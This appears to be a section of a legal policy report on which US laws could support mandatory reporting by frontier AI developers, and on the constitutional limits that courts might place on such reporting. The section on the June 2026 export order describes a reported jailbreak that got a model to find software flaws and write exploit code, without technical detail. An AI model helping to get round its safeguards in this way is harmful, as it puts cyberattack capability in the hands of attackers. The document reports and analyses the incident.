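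A survey with a stated purpose and an end date, repeated when the facts change, would resemble the surveys BIS already conducts of other industries. A permanent rule is easier for developers to plan around and reaches companies that officials have missed, but is easier to challenge as regulation. No court appears to have decided whether section 705 covers AI reporting in either form.

### A power with an expiry date

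The Act has had a sunset clause since 1950, so most of its powers end on a set date unless Congress extends them. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 reauthorisations. Congress usually acts in time, but it has let the powers lapse at least twice in the past 40 years. The first lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, covered all the fighting in the Gulf War.

The second lapse began when the powers expired on 30 September 2025. A spending law, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119-37* (2025), ended it on 12 November. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) gives the new expiry date as 30 January 2026. According to an updated version of *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), the 2026 defence authorisation law extended the powers again, to 30 September 2026.

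Congress has since extended the powers again, moving the sunset date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The extension is in H.R. 6500, a bill to keep the government funded, whose text appears in the Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September. Trump signed the bill the next day, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

| Date of law | Powers extended to |
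|---|---|
| August 2018 | 30 September 2025 |
| 12 November 2025, after a six-week lapse | 30 January 2026 |
| December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| 2 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

The 2018 law set the Defense Production Act to expire seven years later. The three extensions since then have added about eleven weeks, eight months and ten weeks. Such short extensions are a poor basis for a permanent reporting scheme. If BIS's quarterly rule had been in force, the notifications due on 15 October 2025 would have fallen in the middle of the lapse. Those due on 15 January 2027 would fall five weeks after the current expiry date.

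Some actions taken under the Act remain in effect after it lapses. The law firm Haynes Boone, in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, advised that agencies could not issue new rated contracts, which suppliers must put ahead of other work, until Congress renewed the Act. Agencies could arguably still place new orders under rated contracts they had already awarded. This exception would be of little help to BIS, because a regulation requiring reports is not a contract.

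### Would section 705 survive a lapse?

Section 705 lets the President collect information while the Act is in effect and "for a period of two years thereafter", a time limit that is hard to reconcile with the sunset clause. Read alone, those words would let BIS keep demanding reports until December 2028 even if the Act lapsed this month.

The government could argue that Congress must have meant the two-year period to have some effect. It could also rely on the principle that a specific provision normally prevails over a general one. Section 705 deals specifically with how long the information power lasts, whereas the sunset clause covers most of the Act.

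But Congress exempted four provisions from the sunset clause, and section 705 is not one of them. A note in the U.S. Code also refers readers to the sunset clause for the termination of section 705. When two provisions conflict, courts often prefer the later one, and the sunset clause is newer. The two-year wording presumably dates from 1950, since none of the amendments listed in the Code added it. The amendment notes in *Title 50—War and National Defense* show that Congress replaced the relevant part of the sunset clause in 2009.

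One reading gives both provisions some effect. Section 706 preserves prosecutions and lawsuits over offences and liabilities that arose before the Act's powers ended. The government would need evidence for those cases, and the two-year period may exist so that officials can collect it. BIS could then investigate a past violation after a lapse but could not start a new survey of AI developers. This reading seems the most plausible, though it is far from certain.

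Suppose BIS sends a developer a mandatory survey on 1 December 2026, with answers due on 31 December, and the Act lapses on 11 December. The developer has not missed the deadline when the Act lapses, so the government would have to rely on the two-year wording to require an answer. If the answers had been due on 5 December and the developer had wilfully ignored the survey, prosecutors could still bring charges in 2027.

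Congress might backdate a later renewal to cover the gap. It did something similar in October 1992, when it amended section 705 and deemed the changes effective from 1 March. But the Constitution forbids punishing someone for conduct that was not a crime at the time. If section 705 did end with the lapse, a developer that ignored a new demand during the gap should be safe from prosecution for doing so, whatever Congress did later.

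### What H.R. 7688 would change

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, or H.R. 7688, would replace these short extensions with one lasting until 30 September 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would also make three changes to the rules on collecting information:

- The maximum fine for failing to comply would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.
- The maximum fine for breaching confidentiality would rise by the same amount.
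- The President could not use the power to obtain sensitive personal information, meaning information whose loss or disclosure could cause substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness.

The larger fine would still be small for a leading AI developer. The limit on personal information would not affect reports about compute or clusters, but developers might need to remove users' conversations from the test results they send.

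The bill would not settle whether the Act covers AI safety reports. It would create a subcommittee of officials to study how emerging technologies, including AI, affect activities essential to national defence. The government could cite this as evidence that Congress sees AI as part of the Act's subject, but studying a technology is different from requiring its developers to report. The bill would also add public health emergencies to the definition of national defence, which would modestly strengthen the case for asking about biological risks.

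Under the new restrictions on emergency powers, the President could give government orders priority only to deal with a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service lists no such condition for collecting information.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *To modernize and reauthorize the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026) records that members introduced the bill on 25 February 2026 and that the Financial Services Committee reported it on 15 April. The committee voted 41–0. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio proposed in June, would add the text to the annual defence authorisation bill. By mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate, and as of 6 December the proposal does not appear to have become law by either route.

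## Which other existing laws could support a threshold?

If the Defense Production Act lapses on 11 December, or a court reads it narrowly, the President will need another statute. Export control law is the most forceful option. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used it to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide. But it covers only exports, so it is poorly suited to requiring regular reports. Emergency economic powers require a foreign connection, and contract terms affect only companies that sell to the government. The Federal Communications Commission probably has no power over AI developers. The Federal Trade Commission can already demand annual reports from companies, but it has used that power only for narrower studies of AI.

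### Export controls: the AI Diffusion Rule

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which also cover some transfers within the United States. If a company in California gives controlled technology to a foreign employee there, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to the employee's home country.

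A week before Biden left office, BIS used the Act to set a compute threshold. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) mostly restricted exports of AI chips, but also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models to any country. The licence requirement covered models trained using at least 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's 2023 order, unless the developer had published the weights.

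The threshold could rise without any action by BIS, because the rule exempted a model if its developer had used less compute than it would take to match the best published model on common benchmarks. If matching that model would take 4 × 10^26 operations, a developer could export without a licence the weights of an unpublished model trained using 3 × 10^26 operations, even though this was well over the original threshold. The exemption was presumably included because restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download one as good. A developer unsure whether its model was exempt could ask BIS to confirm that it was.

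This threshold determined when a company needed a licence, not when it had to report. A company that trained a model using 10^27 operations in Texas and kept the weights there would not have had to report anything to BIS. Employing foreign researchers would have made little difference, because the rule exempted permanent employees of companies based in the United States and 18 other places, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

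The rule did require regular reports from some data centre operators. BIS could approve an operator to receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return the operator would have had to:

- account twice a year for its chips, facility by facility;
- keep records for five years;
- let BIS audit its records and buildings;
- have an outside assessor certify its security every year.

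BIS could withdraw the approval from an operator that broke these conditions. So the 2018 Act can support regular reports with checks and a penalty, as long as the company wants something that needs a licence. BIS could in theory apply the same method to developers, by requiring a licence for foreign staff to work with the weights of large models and waiving it for companies that report their training runs. Leading developers employ many foreign researchers, so most would probably agree to report. This would be an indirect way to collect information, and a court might well question whether a report on biological weapons tests was relevant to licensing foreign staff.

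The rule was never tested in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was starting to rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told enforcement officers not to apply it in the meantime, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

### The letter of 12 June 2026

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement applies at once, without a public rule or a comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

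On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". That covered a customer in London, a student in Boston on a visa, and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

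Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although the letter did not forbid Americans to use them. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had about 90 minutes to comply and no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited. One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The other is the 2018 Act's provision on emerging technologies essential to national security, which lets the Commerce Department impose "interim controls".

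The military intelligence rule is a bad fit for a worldwide order. It is hard to see why keeping a model away from Russian spies should require a Canadian law firm to get a licence. Lutnick's best answer would be that Anthropic could not reliably tell the law firm from the spies, so only a complete ban would work.

The provision on emerging technologies has no list of countries, and its interim controls expressly include informing a person that a licence is required. However, the Act requires an interagency and public notice process before officials identify an emerging technology. Six days after the letter, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had completed that process. They also asked about the evidence, the criteria for lifting the order, and whether other companies' models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department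 on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

Kessler gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said no interagency review had taken place and none was necessary, because "is informed" letters do not follow the same process as licence applications. That may be a good defence of the letter under the military intelligence rule, but it does not explain how the Commerce Department met the conditions in the Act's provision on emerging technologies.

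### Is using a model an export?

The larger legal problem is that Anthropic's customers never receive a copy of the model. They send a prompt, and Anthropic's servers send back an answer. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control, some of which fit the rules much better than others.

| Possible export | Who would need a licence to receive it | Fit with the rules |
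|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees with access to them, and foreign data centres | Good, since whoever has the weights can run the model |
| Dangerous answers, such as working code for a cyberattack | Foreign users who ask for them | Arguable, since controlled "technology" includes information needed to develop or use other controlled items |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Poor |

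In his letter, Lutnick named the models themselves and did not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. So the order's legality for ordinary customers depends on the last row.

The Commerce Department's record weighs against treating remote access as an export. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter. Even the Diffusion Rule, which was much stricter than earlier rules, let approved data centre operators continue offering remote access to AI models.

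Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the wording of the regulations, under which a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable users don't see the model's weights or architecture.

The essay also considers the government's likely reply that access might eventually give away much of what the weights contain, because a rival can send a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay responds that skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes that version. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not bring software under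 the rule, it is hard to see why it should bring access to AI under it. This is a good argument, but the comparison is not perfect. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese developers distil its models, so the government could argue that the danger is more than theoretical.

Congress has also acted as if BIS had no power over remote access. On 12 January 2026 the House voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access as well as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate version's sponsors wrote that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address remote access", in the Office of Sen. McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields'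 *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), and does not appear to have become law since. Courts give limited weight to unfinished bills, because legislators sometimes propose a law merely to remove a doubt. But together with the advisory opinions and the 2016 explanation, the bill makes a fairly strong case that Lutnick exceeded his authority over ordinary users, though he was probably within it on the weights.

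### What the two sides said had happened

Both sides agreed that another company had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. The company was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and how Anthropic had responded.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the administration's account, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He compared the result to a working cyber weapon and described the export control as a reluctant last resort. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump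 admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In Axios' *Scoop* on the letter, an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, called the order a misunderstanding. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic also said that outside testers and the US and British governments had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal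 jailbreak.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, and the government published no evidence to contradict them. Lawyers at Spencer Fane, who represented a customer suing over the order, give an account somewhat less flattering to Anthropic than the company's own. They write that Amazon's researchers used Fable both to find the flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit them, but they agree that weaker models could do the same.

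At the July hearing, Kessler said the order came from the government's own evaluation of the risks and denied that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted it. He referred questions about the analysis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. Based on public information, Anthropic's description of the jailbreak seems closer to the truth. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic had dismissed a reasonable request to pause.

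### How the government lifted the order

Lutnick relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed offline. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

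On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter, which Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that customers regained access to Fable the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days.

Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter also records that the company committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and inform it of malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised to give officials access to its frontier models before release. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its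 commitments.

No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's powers. It dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

The letter of 12 June contained no threshold or request for reports. It named two models made by one company, and other developers could not tell from it whether their own models were at risk. The government obtained a promise of information by bargaining over a ban, but the exact terms are not public. Kessler has since reminded other developers that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary scheme.

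BIS could do this more openly. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could describe the models that concern it in a temporary category of the public control list, which would give every developer the same capability threshold. Developers whose models exceed it would have to apply for licences, to which BIS could attach reporting conditions. The dispute over remote access would remain and would affect far more companies.

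### Emergency economic powers and cloud customers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), passed in 1977, applies once the President has declared a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The President can then regulate or block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The President can also require anyone to keep records of such transactions and report on them, which makes the Act more useful for a reporting threshold than a statute that only provides for licences.

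Biden relied on IEEPA for the cloud computing provisions of his 2023 order. BIS proposed a rule to carry them out in January 2024, nearly eight months before it proposed its rule for AI developers. The cloud rule would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and to report those customers' risky training runs within 15 days of learning of them.

Suppose a Singaporean company and a Californian company each rent a cluster in Virginia and use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that could help with cyberattacks. The cloud provider would have had to report the Singaporean company's run but not the Californian company's, even if the models were equally dangerous. A developer training in its own data centre would have had no cloud provider to report it. So the government would have learned very little from the rule about the leading American developers.

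Its advantage was that the report would come from the cloud company instead of the developer. The cloud company knows roughly how much computing power it has rented out and has less reason than its customer to keep a large training run secret.

The public had until 29 April 2024 to comment, and BIS appears never to have issued a final rule. The instruction to collect reports on training runs ended with Biden's order, but the identity checks had a separate basis in an order Trump signed on 19 January 2021, so he could revive that part more easily. The Diffusion Rule, which BIS later abandoned, would have partly overlapped with this proposal. It advised cloud providers to ask foreign customers training a model above its threshold whether they planned to export the weights.

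IEEPA would be an even shakier basis than export control law for an order like the one to Anthropic, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, although the Treasury's IEEPA sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. Congress has barred the President from using IEEPA to control "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. This objection would apply much less to a duty to report who rented a cluster, because that duty would not stop anyone from sending or receiving information.

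### What the government can ask of its suppliers

A government department can put almost any requirement in a contract if the supplier agrees. It could require an AI developer to report quarterly on training runs above 10^26 operations, hand over safety test results and admit auditors. This would not need new legislation, because Congress has already authorised agencies to buy what they need and has let the President set policies for economical and efficient purchasing. The reporting could last as long as the contract, and the department could terminate the contract if the developer stopped reporting.

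Trump has already used federal purchasing to influence how developers build models. In July 2025 he ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and to write those standards into their contracts. A clause on training compute would be easier to check than one on neutrality.

The conditions need some connection to the purchase. An army that relies on a model can reasonably ask how the developer protects the weights and how the model performed in safety tests. It has a weaker claim to information about an unreleased model that the developer has never offered it, although it might say it wants to plan future purchases. The further a clause moves from the product, the more it resembles the order that a court struck down in 1996, which used contracts to regulate labour disputes.

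A developer can also refuse the terms and give up federal business, a loss that a company with hundreds of millions of customers might tolerate. And the government may cut off a supplier itself, as it did with Anthropic in early 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. The court called the evidence behind these measures "slim" and ruled that they were unconstitutional retaliation. In September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

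Whatever the merits of that dispute, an agency that refuses to buy from a developer has no contract through which to ask it for reports, so contract terms are least useful when relations between the government and a developer are worst.

### The December 2025 order and the FCC

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which mainly targets state AI laws. It also directs the chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to open a proceeding on "whether to adopt a Federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override conflicting state laws. The order sets no threshold and does not specify what developers should report.

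According to FedScoop, FCC chair Brendan Carr said "We're going to initiate a proceeding" and that the agency was open-minded about the result. The FCC had to start within 90 days of the Commerce Department publishing a list of objectionable state laws. The list was due by 11 March 2026, which would have given the FCC until 9 June, but Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found in late April that the list was still missing.

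The FCC does not appear to have opened the proceeding since. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reviewed the past year's main federal attempts to override state AI laws and listed the order, a White House proposal for legislation and a draft statement by the Federal Trade Commission, but nothing from the FCC.

Even if Carr goes ahead, the FCC probably lacks the power. The Communications Act of 1934 covers interstate communication by wire and radio, and it lets the FCC require annual reports from telecommunications carriers. But serving customers over the internet does not make an AI developer a carrier, just as it does not make a bank or bookshop one.

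The FCC had already faced this objection. In 2025, as part of an inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks, it asked whether it could override state AI laws. When Carr first raised the idea, Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) reported that experts doubted the FCC could do this. State attorneys general replied to the inquiry that the question "reaches far beyond the FCC's authority", in comments published by the California Attorney General. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, and two others made the same argument (EPIC, 2026).

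In a discouraging precedent, a federal appeals court held in 2019 that the FCC could not impose a general ban on state net neutrality laws after giving up its own authority to regulate broadband in that way. An agency that has never had authority over AI developers would be in an even weaker position.

### Consumer protection law

The same order assigned a task to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which it would act against AI companies that secretly distort their models' answers, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026). In the statement, the FTC also argues that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict.

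Section 5 of the FTC Act offers little support for a reporting threshold. It lets the FTC pursue a company that lies about its safety testing, but a developer that says nothing about a training run has not necessarily deceived anyone. The FTC would also usually act after the fact, against one company at a time.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act is more promising. It lets the FTC order companies to file "annual or special" reports on their business, conduct and practices, even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 the FTC used this power to ask five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. In September 2025 it sent orders to seven companies that offer chatbots as companions, asking among other things how they test for harm to children.

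The FTC has used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act to require annual reports as well as single studies. In the 1970s it collected yearly financial figures from several hundred of the largest American manufacturers, and a federal appeals court upheld the programme in 1978. The FTC could probably order every company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations to report each year on its training runs, security and tests. Unlike the Defense Production Act, Section 6(b) has no expiry date.

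The wording of Section 6(b) is broad, and whether a product sold to millions of people is safe is an ordinary subject for a consumer protection agency. Developers would object that the FTC exists to protect consumers and competition, and that Congress did not ask it to monitor weapons risks. They would have a point about some of the questions, such as who could steal the weights. The practical difficulty may be greater than the legal one, since the FTC has little of the classified knowledge needed to judge what a developer tells it about cyberattacks or pathogens.

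## What limits would a court place on compulsory reporting?

A court would probably uphold a duty to report basic facts to the government in confidence, such as how much compute a developer has used and where its clusters are. It would be less likely to uphold a duty to assess a model's dangers, and it would probably stop officials from inspecting a data centre before the developer could object. These predictions are based on cases about other industries. When Biden signed the 2023 order, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* treated the President's power to compel the reports as an open question, and no court appears to have ruled on an AI reporting threshold since.

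### Who decides what the statute means

Until 2024, BIS would have had an advantage in any dispute over the Defense Production Act (DPA). Under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), eight months after Biden's order and less than three months before BIS proposed its rule. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still give some weight to a reading that an agency has held consistently for a long time.

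This gives developers only limited help, because the Court also said that Congress can give an agency discretion, and that judges should then decide where that discretion ends and check that the agency has reasoned properly within it. Section 705 of the DPA gives the President that kind of discretion over what information is "necessary or appropriate". So a judge would decide independently whether a report on pathogens relates to administering the Act. If it does, officials would be largely free to choose between a threshold of 10^25 and one of 10^26 operations.

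BIS's long practice of surveying industries might earn its reading of the Act some weight. It has no such history for AI safety reports.

### Is a reporting duty a "major question"?

A developer would also invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress for decisions of great importance. The Supreme Court has used it against a plan to cancel $430 billion of student debt and against a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people.

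The Supreme Court's most important recent decision on emergency powers is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and had used IEEPA, the 1977 law on emergency economic powers, to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. IEEPA lets the President "regulate" importation but does not mention tariffs. On 20 February the Court held, six to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

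Only three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for himself and two others, rejected the government's argument that emergency statutes should be exempt from the doctrine. He quoted Jackson's warning in the steel seizure case that emergency powers tend to "kindle emergencies". Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues thought an ordinary reading of IEEPA was enough to decide the case. So the Court has no majority ruling on whether the doctrine covers emergency statutes.

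The three dissenters would not necessarily vote to uphold an AI reporting order, however. They wanted to exempt foreign affairs from the doctrine, but all three have applied it to domestic policy in earlier cases. Six Justices might therefore apply it to a reporting duty if they saw the duty as business regulation. The government would answer that the duty concerns national defence, where the President has some constitutional power of his own. Roberts stressed that the President has no such power over tariffs in peacetime.

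In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) argues that a court might well have found Biden's order significant enough to trigger the doctrine. Mehra expected developers to spend heavily on compliance and delay products, and cited the 694 AI bills state legislators introduced in 2024 as a sign of the subject's political importance. A developer could add that no President before Biden had used the DPA this way, since Roberts thought it telling that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century.

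The argument about cost is weak. BIS expected its rule to take 5,000 hours a year, which would cost $2.5 million a year even at $500 an hour. The student debt plan would have cost 172,000 times as much. The rule also would not have stopped anyone from training or selling a model.

The two statutes also differ in wording. Trump lost the tariff case because IEEPA's long list of powers does not include tariffs. Section 705 expressly grants the power to require reports, so the only dispute is over which reports it covers. IEEPA does list the power to "investigate", so the tariff ruling does little to weaken the argument for using that statute to collect reports from cloud companies about foreign customers.

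A better argument for the developer is that the government's reasoning would also apply to other industries. If officials can demand quarterly safety reports from AI companies because the armed forces and critical infrastructure depend on their products, they could demand much the same from carmakers and drug companies. Judges might doubt that Congress meant to allow this.

A narrow duty to report is probably not a major question. Even Mehra thinks courts would defer to an order requiring developers to disclose security vulnerabilities as a defence against foreign adversaries, provided the President could show a specific threat and a concrete link to defence. The legal risk would rise sharply if officials began using the reports to decide which models developers could release.

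### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, and a reporting duty makes a company say something. In Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI set out the tests that courts use:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses.
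- **Intermediate scrutiny**, from the *Central Hudson* case of 1980, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and not be more extensive than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review**, named after a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising, applies to commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". They need only be reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome. The government usually wins.

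Courts used to apply *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures by businesses. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which concerned notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, the Supreme Court refused to apply it, partly because abortion is a controversial subject. Companies have since argued that many other subjects are controversial, including whether glyphosate causes cancer, and have sometimes won.

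Most of the rulings closest to AI reporting come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court considered a state law requiring social media companies to report how they dealt with content such as hate speech and misinformation. It held that these reports were not commercial speech and that the law would probably fail strict scrutiny.

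The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). An Oregon law requires drug manufacturers to report their costs and profits to a state agency and to explain large price increases. The court treated these reports as commercial speech because they contain economic information about particular products on sale, and it held that the law survived intermediate scrutiny.

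*Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a Ninth Circuit decision of 9 November 2026, is the most useful guide to these limits. The law firm WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that California may, for now, require large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court saw these as facts that matter to investors. But it held that the state probably could not require companies to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or their own financial risks from climate change. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges objected that risk reports would force companies to make predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject. The panel was divided and its ruling was preliminary, so these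 limits could still change.

A developer's training compute resembles a factory's own emissions, because the company can calculate the number from its records. The results of tests the developer has already run are also facts. But BIS's proposed question about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security" looks more like a climate risk report, because the developer would have to decide what counts as a risk.

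This gives a compute threshold a legal advantage over a capability threshold that developers must apply to their own models. A developer can count operations without expressing an opinion, but it can hardly say whether its model poses a "serious risk" without expressing one. Trump's 2026 order avoids this problem because the National Security Agency does the testing and makes the judgment.

The closest case about AI is *X.AI v. Bonta*. California requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering twelve topics such as the data's sources and whether it includes personal information. xAI sued, and on 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that the judge treated the summaries as commercial speech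 because they help customers compare models. Although he might have found them factual and uncontroversial, he applied intermediate scrutiny because the case had little to do with misleading advertising. He wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning later with better evidence.

The judge rejected a second complaint, that the law was unconstitutionally vague because its list of topics was not exhaustive. That ruling would help BIS, whose proposed rule allowed questions about subjects it did not list.

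xAI has appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation, filed a brief on California's side arguing for a relaxed test. In a Supreme Court brief filed the same month as the ruling, xAI (2026) argued that the Ninth Circuit had "radically expanded" what counts as commercial speech. If the Supreme Court came to agree, even a duty to report training compute would be harder to defend.

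### Does it matter that the reports are confidential?

BIS promised to keep developers' answers secret, unlike California's summaries, which are public. A report that only officials read may raise no free speech issue. Governments routinely collect tax returns and survey answers, and in 1995 a federal appeals court held that the tax authorities could require a lawyer to report large cash payments without violating the First Amendment.

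The Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024) shows that keeping reports confidential does not by itself protect a reporting requirement from a compelled-speech challenge. California had required online businesses to assess the risks their services posed to children and to give the state those assessments on request. According to Business2Community, a business news site, the court rejected the state's argument that confidential reports are not compelled speech. It applied strict scrutiny because businesses had to "opine on potential harm to children". In a blog post welcoming the decision, *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, law professor Goldman (2024) predicted that the ruling would also help to invalidate compulsory risk assessments in AI laws.

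Keeping reports confidential might even weaken the government's case. Courts have treated reports as commercial speech because they inform customers or investors, and a confidential report on an unreleased model informs neither. In the Oregon drug case, the Ninth Circuit still upheld the reporting duty, although manufacturers had made more than 10,500 trade secret claims by December 2023 and the agency had published none of that information. But those drugs were already on the market, so the comparison works better for released models than for planned training runs.

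If a court did apply strict scrutiny, the government would rely on national security as its compelling interest. It could argue that confidential questions to a handful of companies are about as narrow as a reporting duty can be. Trump's voluntary framework would weaken that argument, because the judges in *Sanchez* counted voluntary reporting among the less burdensome alternatives. Officials would therefore need evidence that developers were withholding important information.

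A judge would probably see a report of how many operations were used to train a model as more like a tax return than a written assessment of harm to children. But no court has decided this question, and this prediction is less certain than the one about the DPA's wording.

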